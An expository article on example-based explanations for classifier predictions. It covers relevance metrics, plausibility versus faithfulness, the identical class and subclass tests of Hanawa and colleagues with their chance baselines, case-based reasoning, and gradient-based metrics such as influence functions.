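# Plausibility criteria for example-based explanations of classifier predictions

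## Explaining a prediction by showing a training example

An example-based explanation justifies a machine-learning system's prediction by showing, alongside the input, one or more labeled examples that the system learned from. It is a method from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable to people. Many other explanations in this field highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction, such as pixels or words.

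Suppose a program that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles labels a photograph of a cat "animal". To explain this prediction, a second program picks a training photograph to display. If it displays another cat, labelled "animal", few people would object. If it displays a frog, also labelled "animal", the label agrees with the prediction, but it seems odd to say that this cat is an animal because that frog is one. If it displays a lorry, labelled "vehicle", the explanation contradicts the prediction it should support. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) used the cat and the frog in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* to show that an explanation can have the right label and still be nonsensical. A computer can detect the mismatched lorry by comparing its label with the prediction, but this check misses the frog because the training photographs have no label that separates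 frogs from cats.

The program in this example is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set of inputs paired with their correct classes. The class it assigns to a new input is called the predicted label. The classifier receives each input as a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the network uses the numbers from the last hidden layer to compute a probability for each class.

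Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern these computations, to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For a photograph of a cat whose correct class is "animal", the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.

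### The general recipe

Most methods that explain by example follow the same steps, which Hanawa and colleagues write in a general form. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training set, made up of pairs $z = (x, y)$ of an input and its class. A new input $x_{\text{test}}$ arrives and the classifier predicts the label $\hat{y}_{\text{test}}$. Join the two into a pair $z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}})$. A relevance metric $R$ then takes this pair and one training example and returns a number, and the explanation is the training example with the highest number:

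$$\bar{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z)$$

The pair $z_{\text{test}}$ contains the predicted label because the true label of a new input is unknown when the prediction is made. The recipe therefore works for both right and wrong predictions. It does not specify the metric $R$, which can compare raw pixels, hidden layers or gradients. This choice determines whether the viewer sees the cat, the frog or the lorry.

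Classifier predictions are still routinely explained by showing training examples, often several instead of one. *NObSP* (2026) computes a vector of contributions to the predicted class for each input and retrieves the training samples whose vectors point in the most similar direction. For language models, *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) compares explanations made of 1, 5, 10 and 25 training examples, because a person can't read a ranking of the whole training set.

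According to *Comparables XAI* (2026), a similar example supports a prediction because a user who sees that two cases have similar attributes expects them to have similar outcomes. This is easy to apply to house prices, since a buyer can check that the comparison house has the same size and location. It is harder with photographs, because the user has to guess which features make them similar under the metric. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes two items that are both red and round, where the viewer thinks the colour mattered but the model relied on the shape. A user who can't see any likeness is unlikely to accept the similar case as an explanation, as Hüllermeier (2020) points out in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*.

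### Post hoc explanation and nearest-neighbour prediction

Some classifiers do predict by looking up similar examples. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, stores the training set, finds the k stored examples closest to a new input, and predicts the most common class among them. With k = 3, if two of the neighbours are animals and one is a vehicle, it predicts "animal". Showing the neighbours explains such a prediction because their labels produced it. *CogCBR*, a system that screens people's gait for signs of neurodegenerative disease, also predicts by a weighted vote of the retrieved cases, in which closer cases count for more, and it describes its explanations as intrinsic for that reason.

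Once trained, a neural network computes its output from its parameters, without using the training set. If the cat photograph shown in the explanation were deleted, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier would have to use another neighbour and its prediction might change, but the trained network's prediction would stay the same. The photograph did help shape the network's parameters during training, but so did every other photograph, and a high similarity score doesn't measure how much any one of them contributed.

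Explaining a network's prediction by showing neighbouring training examples is post hoc, because a separate procedure supplies the explanation after the model has made its prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a tumour classified as malignant because the model treats it as very similar to certain other tumours. He counts it as an advantage that this approach can explain an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, and he warns that optimising such explanations to satisfy an audience may produce misleading but plausible ones.

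Hüllermeier describes the neighbours in a post hoc explanation as a kind of surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the complicated one. He defends the practice by arguing that most learning methods tend to give similar inputs the same class, so the surrogate will usually agree with the original model. He grants that there must be exceptions, where similar inputs fall on opposite sides of a class boundary. Even when the two models agree, his argument does not establish whether the network reached its answer in a comparable way.

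The lorry can appear as the explanation for "animal" because the network makes the prediction and a separate metric picks the example, and the two need not agree. This could not happen in a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, where the neighbour's label is the prediction. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues remove the separation. They build a network in which stored cases activate according to their distance from the input, and the network predicts the class with the largest total activation, so the cases shown are the ones that produced the prediction. Most other work on relevance metrics takes the trained network as given.

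### From case-based reasoning to hidden layers

Reasoning from precedents is older than its use on neural networks. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and adapting its solution. *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City* traces it to Roger Schank and his students, with the first systems appearing in the early 1980s. In the standard cycle described by Poché and colleagues, a system retrieves a past case, reuses and revises its solution, and retains the result for next time. Post hoc explanation by example keeps only the retrieval step, using the retrieved case to justify a prediction the network has already made.

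Rich Caruana and colleagues made this move in 1999, in a short paper with a title that describes it well: *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*. Their network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction they ran the patient's data through the network, recorded the activations of the hidden layer, and looked for the past patients whose activations were closest. If $h(x)$ is the list of hidden-layer activations for input $x$, the distance is

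$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2,$$

the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, and the relevance metric is that distance with its sign reversed. The attraction is that the network itself now has a say in what counts as similar. Two patients may differ in many recorded details and still lie close together in the hidden layer, if training made those details unimportant for predicting death.

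An example with invented numbers shows how the same method could return the frog. Suppose the animal-or-vehicle network has a hidden layer of only two units, and the new cat has activations (0.8, 0.3). The training photographs include a cat at (0.7, 0.5), a frog at (0.8, 0.2) and a lorry at (0.1, 0.9), whose distances from the new cat are about 0.22, 0.10 and 0.92. The lorry is far away, as it should be in a network that separates animals from vehicles. The frog is nearer than the cat, so it becomes the explanation, even though the arithmetic is correct and the network may be working properly.

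Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, point to parallel work by Shin and Park in South Korea from the same year as that of Caruana's group. Shin and Park also used a network to make the predictions and a case base to explain them. They measured similarity on the inputs, after weighting each feature by its importance to the network. In one version, they set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. Features that changed the predictions more were then given more weight in the search for neighbours.

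Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that paired a network with a case base for explanation in this sense. These papers described 21 distinct systems. Caruana's paper reports no trials with users and no detailed results on how well the method worked. Of the later papers that Keane and Kenny examined, fewer than five adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier for people to interpret.

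### Plausibility and faithfulness

The displayed example can be judged on its plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to the people who receive it, and on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave these definitions their now standard form and complained that researchers often conflated the two or didn't say which one they were evaluating.

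An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a system could display a random training photograph of a cat whenever the network labels a cat "animal". Viewers will find this explanation sensible, but it would be the same for a completely different network that gave the same label, so it can't reflect how either network works.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but implausible. If the nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 compares raw pixels, the nearest neighbour of a cat crouching on a green lawn may well be a frog on a leaf. The classifier then outputs "animal" only because the frog's label is "animal". Showing the frog is as faithful as an explanation can be, but many viewers would find it absurd.

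Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that human ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility instead. They raise the same objection to evaluations that rely on correct labels supplied by people, because those labels reflect human ideas of what the model should do.

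Measuring faithfulness directly is hard because nobody has a readable record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, with researchers using indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and reaching conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

Neither property depends on the prediction being right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can be wrong while its explanation accurately reflects the reasoning behind the error. Keane and Kenny show how this could look when the explanation is a set of training examples. A network reads a handwritten "6" as "0", and the nearest training images look like sixes but are labelled "0". These images are worthless as a justification for the prediction, but a developer who sees them will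 know to check the labels.

"Plausible" has another sense in work on counterfactual explanations, where it usually means realistic. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different prediction. For example, it might tell a rejected borrower that they would have got the loan if their monthly spending had been lower. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) measures plausibility by the distance to the nearest real example of the same class, to rule out advice such as earning a negative income. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) requires that the feature values not be outliers. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) requires that the changed input could have come from the true distribution of data in the target class. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual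 Explanations* (2021) criticizes this variation in usage within the field.

Poché and colleagues observe that examples taken straight from the training set are plausible by definition, in the sense of being realistic data. The frog meets this criterion because it is a photograph of a real frog, but its relation to the cat makes it a poor explanation.

### Latent subclasses

The frog can appear because the class "animal" includes several kinds of item. A latent subclass is a distinct kind of item within a class that has no label of its own in the classifier's training. Cats and frogs are latent subclasses of "animal", and aeroplanes and cars are latent subclasses of "vehicle". People can still tell these subclasses apart in the photographs, so researchers can measure plausibility by counting how often the displayed example belongs to the same class, or the same latent subclass, as the input.

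Hanawa and colleagues argue that if a classifier labels a cat as an animal, the training example used to explain the prediction should be another cat rather than, say, a frog. They concede that some users may accept the frog, since both creatures have eyes and having eyes is part of what makes something an animal. But a designer can't count on every user to think of that grouping, they argue, and only an example from the same subclass should satisfy everybody. This is sensible as a cautious default, but it depends on how finely one divides the class. A cat breeder may regard a Siamese as a poor match for a tabby. Also, someone who wants to know how the network identifies animals in general may learn little from a second cat.

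A harder problem is that the network may not distinguish cats from frogs. Training on the labels "animal" and "vehicle" rewards it for telling animals from vehicles, but not directly for telling one animal from another. If it treats cats and frogs alike, the frog may be the more faithful explanation, and a metric that always returns a cat would add a distinction the network doesn't make. Hanawa and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that any explanation will fail to match subclasses if the model ignores them. That claim is too strong, because a metric that compares raw pixels doesn't use the model and could still return a cat.

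## Class matching and subclass matching as tests of plausibility

Hanawa and colleagues turn the objections to the lorry and the frog into two requirements that a computer can check. An explanation either passes or fails each one, so a researcher can test explanations for hundreds of inputs and report the percentage that pass. Researchers don't have to ask anyone whether an explanation is convincing, which makes the tests easy to run but means that their connection to plausibility depends on an argument.

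### The two requirements

The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class that the model predicted for the input. In the notation of the general recipe, with $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ as the displayed example and its label,

$$\arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = (\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \implies \bar{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}.$$

If the model labels a cat "animal", a frog passes the class matching test as an example explanation and a lorry fails. If the model mistakes the cat for a vehicle, the lorry passes and another cat fails. The test ignores the input's true class because the explanation is supposed to support the model's prediction.

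The label $\bar{y}$ comes from the training set and can differ from the trained model's prediction for the same example. A training photograph of a frog mislabelled as "vehicle" would fail the identical class test as an explanation for "animal", even if the model would classify the photograph as an animal. Poché and colleagues worry about a slightly different mismatch, between the model's predictions for the similar example and for the input. They think this would confuse a user who expected the example to support the model's decision. A viewer who sees only the training label would notice when it differs from the prediction for the input, which is what the identical class test measures, but not when the two predictions differ.

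The identical subclass test is stricter. Write $s(z)$ for the latent subclass of an item. If the prediction is correct, so that $\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = y_{\text{test}}$, the test requires

$$\arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \bar{z} \implies s(\bar{z}) = s(z_{\text{test}}).$$

Under the subclass test, an example used to explain the prediction for a cat must also be a cat. Each subclass lies inside a single class, so any example that passes this test also passes the identical class test.

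Hanawa and colleagues apply the subclass test only to correct predictions, because no training example could pass both tests when the prediction is wrong. Suppose again that the model labels the cat "vehicle". An example would have to be another cat to pass the subclass test, but cats are labeled "animal", and the class test requires an example labeled "vehicle".

This is logical, but it removes many of the inputs for which people most need an explanation. One dataset in the experiments is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that include cats, frogs, aeroplanes and trucks. After Hanawa and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, their three models for this dataset classified about 92%, 84% and 71% of inputs correctly, so the subclass test gives no information about 8% to 29% of the inputs, depending on the model. It would also leave out the handwritten "6" that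 a network misclassified as "0", although the training images shown to explain that prediction pointed to a fault in the labels.

The subclass test can also miss some of a network's errors. The network might confuse a cat with a frog and still output "animal", which counts as a correct prediction. The test then requires a cat as the explanatory example and counts a frog as a failure, even though the frog would have revealed the confusion.

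A relevance metric's score on either test is its success rate, the share of test inputs for which the top-ranked example meets the requirement. Hanawa and colleagues compute it on 500 sampled inputs and repeat the whole procedure ten times, training a model each time. A high success rate on the class test also means that anyone who sees the displayed example's label can guess what the model predicted, whether or not the explanation is plausible. quanda is a software toolkit for evaluating training data attribution, the scoring of training examples by their contribution to a given output. Its documentation, *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, classifies the class test by this use, listing prediction of the model's decision from the attributions as a practical task, separate from comparisons with a ground truth.

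Both tests have a stricter version for displays of several examples, because Hanawa and colleagues expect users to be more confident in a prediction when several examples support it. Let $\bar{z}^{\,j} = (\bar{x}^{\,j}, \bar{y}^{\,j})$ be the training example with the $j$-th highest relevance. The top-k identical class test requires $\bar{y}^{\,j} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}$ for every $j$ from 1 to $k$. The top-k identical subclass test requires $s(\bar{z}^{\,j}) = s(z_{\text{test}})$ for the same $j$, and again applies only to correct predictions. With $k = 10$, the value they use, a set with nine matching examples fails just as a set with none does. If each of the ten examples independently had a 90% chance of matching, the set would pass only about 35% of the time.

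### Merging classes at random

The subclass test requires subclasses that the researcher knows but the classifier never received as labels. Hanawa and colleagues obtain them by randomly assigning the classes of an ordinary labelled dataset to two new classes, A and B. With CIFAR-10, for example, A might contain cats, ships, frogs, trucks and deer, and B might contain birds, dogs, horses, cars and aeroplanes. The researchers train the model only on the labels A and B, then use the original labels to score the explanations. Each photograph has exactly one original label, so the scoring is unambiguous.

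Dividing the classes into animals and vehicles would be more natural than grouping them at random, and Hanawa and colleagues use that division to introduce the problem. Their experiments use random groups because a fixed taxonomy would favour any metric that happened to suit it. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare metrics with one another.

Random merging makes the merged classes unlike real ones. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) use the same design in *DualView* to evaluate a training data attribution method. They point out that random grouping leaves no semantic similarity between the subclasses of a merged class, which is why they expect a good method to return an example from the input's original class. But the subclasses of a real class are usually similar. Most of the animals in CIFAR-10 have eyes and legs, and many of them stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise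 animals partly from features that cats and frogs share. A network that must put cats with ships and dogs with aeroplanes has few shared features to use. It probably has to learn something about each kind separately, and a relevance metric that uses the network can then distinguish them. Success rates from random merging may therefore overstate how often the same metric would find a cat for a cat image under the natural label "animal".

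Hanawa and colleagues answer a related worry, that a classifier might ignore subclasses altogether. They inspected the hidden layers of the models in their experiments and concluded that the layers capture the subclasses, if imperfectly. This supports using the test on those models, but it doesn't show that a network trained on natural classes would keep their subclasses equally distinct.

Random merging also makes the mismatches look less plausible to a viewer. People can reasonably disagree about whether a frog helps explain why a cat is an animal, but hardly anyone would accept a ship as the reason a cat belongs to class A.

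### What a metric can score by chance

Suppose the training set contains $N$ examples, spread evenly over $C$ original classes. A metric that picks one at random passes the subclass test with probability $(N/C)/N = 1/C$. Yolcu and colleagues give this figure as the expected score of a random method, which is correct for a metric that uses no information. But a metric can score higher without any information about subclasses, just by finding the right merged class.

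Consider a metric that always finds the right merged class and then picks at random within it. If that merged class contains $m$ original classes, the pick matches the input's subclass with probability $1/m$. If the test inputs are also spread evenly over the original classes, a share $m/C$ of them belongs to this merged class, which therefore adds $(m/C)(1/m) = 1/C$ to the overall success rate. The size $m$ cancels. With two merged classes of sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$, the total is

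$$\frac{m_1}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{m_1} + \frac{m_2}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{m_2} = \frac{2}{C}.$$

When ten original classes are split into two superclasses, a random pick from the input's own superclass has an expected subclass-matching score of 0.2. If the split is five and five, every input has a one-in-five chance of a match. If it is three and seven, three tenths of the inputs have a one-in-three chance and the rest have a one-in-seven chance, which also averages to 0.2. For four original classes, the expected score is 0.5, whether the split is two and two or one and three. A random pick from all classes would score 0.1 with ten classes and 0.25 with four.

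In practice, the result needs a small correction because the test includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly. If the model is more accurate on some original classes than on others, these inputs are not spread evenly across the classes, and an uneven split can then move the figure away from $2/C$. An even split still gives exactly $2/C$ if the original classes are the same size in the training set.

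The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on these baselines. A score of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 would mean that the metric usually recovers information about subclasses that the labels A and B don't contain. The same score on AG News, a collection of news headlines in four classes, is barely better than picking any headline from the right merged class. The halfway point between the baseline and a perfect score is 0.6 for ten classes and 0.75 for four. Hanawa and colleagues mention a chance level in passing without giving a number, and their full results highlight every average success rate above 0.5. On AG News and the other four-class dataset in their experiments, a metric with no subclass information could reach that threshold.

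Chance matters much less in the top-k version, but its effect depends on how the classes are split. With ten classes divided evenly, a metric that picks at random within the right merged class would match ten times in a row for about one in ten million inputs. With four classes divided two and two, it would do so for about one in a thousand. But if the four are divided one and three, inputs from the class that is alone in its merged class always pass, so the success rate is at least 0.25.

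### The argument from algorithm aversion

Hanawa and colleagues describe both tests as minimal requirements that any plausible explanation ought to meet, since there is no agreed way to measure plausibility. A metric that fails either test is supposed to be ruled out, but passing doesn't prove that its explanations are convincing. They also have a third requirement, for faithfulness, that the explanations must change when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. In practice the two plausibility tests are used to rank metrics, because none of the metrics they tried passes on every input and they don't set a success rate below which a metric fails.

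They explain why a failure matters by citing algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They argue that an explanation that fails either test looks logically broken, so users will think the model is making errors even when its predictions are accurate, and will eventually start to ignore it.

The evidence they cite for this tendency is strong, but it concerns a different situation. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could tie a cash bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04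 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's.

The model forecast better than the participants did. In the comparison they saw, its average error was about 23 percentile points and theirs was about 27. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who watched both the model and a human saw the model do better. Yet in each of the four studies with a comparison group, people who had watched both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

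These participants saw forecasts miss the true value. They saw no explanations, so they never had to infer from an odd example that the model was wrong. When a classifier shows a frog to explain why a cat is an animal, its prediction is correct, and the viewer can usually confirm this by looking at the cat. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore support the last step of the argument, that people abandon an algorithm after perceiving an error, but they provide no evidence for the earlier step, that a mismatched example makes people perceive one. The earlier step is more credible when the user can't check the prediction, as with a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, because the explanation is then one of the few things the user can judge the model by.

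*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) comes much closer to testing this missing step. Participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when it gave weak explanations, meaning ones that made less sense to people, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. This supports Hanawa and colleagues better than the study they cite. But it doesn't establish whether an image of a frog shown to explain the classification of a cat is weak in this sense, and people who underestimate a system's accuracy don't necessarily ignore the system.

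Even if every step holds, the argument for avoiding explanations that drive users away does not always show that users should stay. If a network does treat cats and frogs alike, a viewer who becomes more cautious after seeing the frog may have learned something useful about the network.

### Plausible to any user

Hanawa and colleagues also argue for the subclass test because users group things differently, so nothing less than a subclass match will satisfy all of them. To test this claim, suppose that each user sorts items into groups and accepts an example only if it is in the same group as the input. A user who thinks in terms of animals and vehicles accepts both the frog and the cat, while one who separates mammals from amphibians accepts only the cat. A subclass match satisfies both users, and any other user whose groups consist of whole subclasses.

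The subclass test doesn't satisfy users who divide the subclasses further, such as a cat breeder who separates Siamese from tabbies. If an example had to satisfy every conceivable grouping, only near-copies of the input would qualify. The subclasses in the test are the classes that the dataset's makers chose to label, and Hanawa and colleagues don't explain why users' distinctions should stop there.

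A weaker version of their claim still holds. An example from the same subclass will probably satisfy more people than one that is only from the right class, since it tends to share more of the features that people notice. This makes the test useful for comparing metrics, but it doesn't show that every passing example is plausible.

Some matching examples are unconvincing. Hanawa and colleagues show the headlines that various metrics select for a network trained on the original four classes of AG News. One input reports that a poll has found John Kerry widening his lead in California, and the network correctly assigns it to "World". One gradient-based metric selects a headline about Yasser Arafat's family quarrelling over his medical records, which passes the class test because its label is also "World". It would pass the subclass test too if "World" were one of the subclasses in a merged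 class. Another metric selects a headline about a poll that puts George Bush two points ahead of Kerry. Most readers would surely prefer this second explanation, but the two headlines get the same score.

### Explanations nearer the decision boundary

Both tests depend only on the group an example belongs to, not on its position within the group. Older work on case-based reasoning treats that position as important. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) observed that the case most similar to the input may not be the best explanation of a prediction, and argued that a case between the input and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is more convincing.

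Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate the idea with a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone who had drunk the same amount as you and was over the legal limit. If she can't find an exact match, her best choice is someone of your weight and gender who had eaten as little as you and drunk less, but was still over the limit. This is an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that holds for a weaker case must also hold for a stronger one. Donal Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, uses that term.

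Explanation-oriented retrieval puts this into practice by replacing similarity with a measure of explanation utility. For an input $Q$ with predicted class $\hat{y}_Q$ and a stored case $X$ with class $y_X$, the utility is

$$U(X, Q) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_X \neq \hat{y}_Q, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_a w_a \, u_a(X_a, Q_a, \hat{y}_Q)}{\sum_a w_a} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sums run over attributes such as weight or units of alcohol, and $w_a$ is the importance of attribute $a$. A domain expert supplies each function $u_a$. For a person whom the system judges to be over the limit, the function for alcohol gives a high value to cases in which the person drank less, declining gradually as the difference grows, and a low value to cases in which the person drank more. The first line of the formula includes the identical class test, so researchers in this tradition agree with Hanawa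 and colleagues that an example from another class shouldn't support a prediction, but they disagree about which example to choose within the class.

The direct evidence for preferring marginal cases is thin. Cummins and Bridge report that in an earlier experiment by Doyle and colleagues, an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the input. Cummins and Bridge's own study used data on 127 people in Dublin pubs who had taken a breathalyser test. They asked 30 staff and students of their department which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. One of their new methods selects the same-class case most similar to a case just across the boundary, and 27 of the 30 preferred its choice to that of the original method, which uses expert-designed functions. But all the methods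 in this study are designed to select marginal cases, so the result shows which method worked best but does not test marginal cases against the nearest neighbour.

Marginal cases also have drawbacks. Cummins and Bridge warn that mislabelled cases tend to lie near the boundary, so a method that searches there is more likely to display one. They also concede some loss of faithfulness, because their classifier predicts by a vote of the nearest cases and then shows the user a different case. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, agree that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, but they add that users may not see the relevance of a case chosen for its usefulness. Doyle's system for advising on bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, therefore adds text identifying the features of the case that support the recommendation.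 When Doyle evaluated the system in a clinic, practitioners found it more useful with this type of explanation. They saw the case, the text and an estimate of the system's confidence together, so the choice of case may not be the reason.

If the a fortiori argument carries over to photographs, an example from another subclass could sometimes be more convincing than one from the same subclass. A sea anemone looks much less like an animal than a cat does. A viewer who knows that anemones are animals, and sees that the training set labels one as an animal, has little reason to doubt the label for the cat. This explanation would fail the subclass test, and it would not convince a viewer who expected the example to resemble the input or who took the anemone for a plant.

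No such argument works for a randomly merged class. People have a rough idea of what makes something more or less clearly an animal, just as they know that drinking more makes someone more likely to be over the limit. But if class A merges cats and ships, they don't know what would make a cat belong to it more clearly than a ship does, so they can't reason from an example in another subclass. The demand for a subclass match is therefore much harder to dispute in the experiments than in the case of the cat and the frog.

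## Similarity formulas and what algebra says about them

Both tests evaluate a relevance metric by the examples it ranks highest. The metric's formula explains many of those rankings and in some cases determines a test's result in advance. Hanawa and colleagues compare fourteen metrics, nine based on the inputs or the network's hidden activations and five based on gradients of the loss.

### Distance, cosine and dot product

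Write $\phi(z)$ for the vector, or list of numbers, that represents an item $z$. The dot product of two vectors, $\langle u, v \rangle = \sum_i u_i v_i$, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The length of a vector is $\lVert u \rVert = \sqrt{\langle u, u \rangle}$. The nine metrics use three formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\ell_2}(z_{\text{test}}, z) &= -\lVert \phi(z_{\text{test}}) - \phi(z) \rVert^2, \\
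R_{\cos}(z_{\text{test}}, z) &= \frac{\langle \phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z) \rangle}{\lVert \phi(z_{\text{test}}) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(z) \rVert}, \\
R_{\text{dot}}(z_{\text{test}}, z) &= \langle \phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z) \rangle.
\end{aligned}$$

Squared distance finds the training example whose numbers differ least from those of the test input. Cosine finds the example whose numbers are in the most similar proportions, whatever their overall size. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

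The dot product is less obviously a measure of similarity. Suppose a linear rule scores each item by taking the dot product of its vector with a vector of weights. If the rule adds $\phi(z)$ to its weights, the score of the test input rises by exactly $\langle \phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z) \rangle$. So the dot product measures how much an example could push the test input's score, and an example with large entries can push hard without looking much like the test input. The identity

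$$\langle u, v \rangle = \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(u, v)$$

makes this explicit. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) uses it to compare ways of matching search queries to documents: the dot product depends on both lengths and the angle, while cosine keeps only the angle.

Squared distance also depends on length, but it penalizes long vectors. For a test vector $u$ and a candidate $v$, expanding the square gives $-\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\langle u, v \rangle - \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$. The term $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by dot product with a penalty of $\lVert v \rVert^2$. This penalty can be too harsh. For the test vector (1, 0), the candidate (3, 0) points in the same direction but has a squared distance of 4, so it ranks below the perpendicular vector (0, 0.5), which has a squared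 distance of 1.25.

Hanawa and colleagues apply each formula to the raw input $x$, to the last hidden layer $h^{\text{last}}$, and to all the hidden layers concatenated, $h^{\text{all}}$. The metrics on raw inputs do not use the model and serve as baselines. The squared distance in $h^{\text{all}}$ is the sum of the squared distances in the individual layers, so a layer with many units or large activations can dominate the result. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, object that any such weighting of layers is arbitrary and propose using gradients to avoid the choice.

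### Metrics built from gradients

Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the test input, computed with its predicted label, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example, computed with its training label. Two of the metrics also use the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Another uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $g g^\top$ over the training inputs and all possible labels, with each label weighted by the model's predicted probability.

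| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | $\langle g_{\text{test}}, g \rangle$ | How much would a small training step on this example reduce the test loss? |
| Grad-Cos | $\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g)$ | How much would it do so if the steps for all examples had the same length? |
| Influence function | $\langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g \rangle$ | How much would the test loss rise if training left this example out? |
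| Relative influence (RelatIF) | $\cos(H^{-1/2} g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1/2} g)$ | How much can reweighting this example change the test loss, for a fixed overall effect on the model? |
| Fisher kernel | $\langle g_{\text{test}}, F^{-1} g \rangle$ | Would small changes to the parameters affect the model's fit to both items in the same way? |

The formula for Grad-Dot comes from a single step of training. A step of size $\eta$ on a training example moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, which changes the test loss by about $-\eta \langle g_{\text{test}}, g \rangle$. If the step instead has a fixed length $\eta$, it moves the parameters by $-\eta g / \lVert g \rVert$ and changes the test loss by about $-\eta \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert \cos(g_{\text{test}}, g)$. Since $\lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert$ is the same for every candidate, ranking candidates by how much this step reduces the test loss gives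 the same order as Grad-Cos.

Hanawa and colleagues credit both metrics to Charpiat and colleagues, but Charpiat's group defines them on gradients of the network's output and argues against using the loss. The group wants to measure how much a parameter change meant to alter the output for one input also alters it for another. They argue that if the training labels are noisy, the loss gradients that remain at the end of training mostly reflect noise the network couldn't fit, and so point in random directions. This is a fair concern about any metric in the table.

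*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how removing a training example would change the test loss, because retraining a model once per example is too slow. Giving an example a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average loss moves the best parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that example's loss and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the parameters move by about $H^{-1} g / N$ and the test loss changes by about $\langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g \rangle / N$, where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss. The factor $1/N$ doesn't affect the ranking of examples. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples, whose losses limit the parameter change more in some directions than in others. The derivation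 assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the average loss curves upward in every direction, and neither is guaranteed for a deep network.

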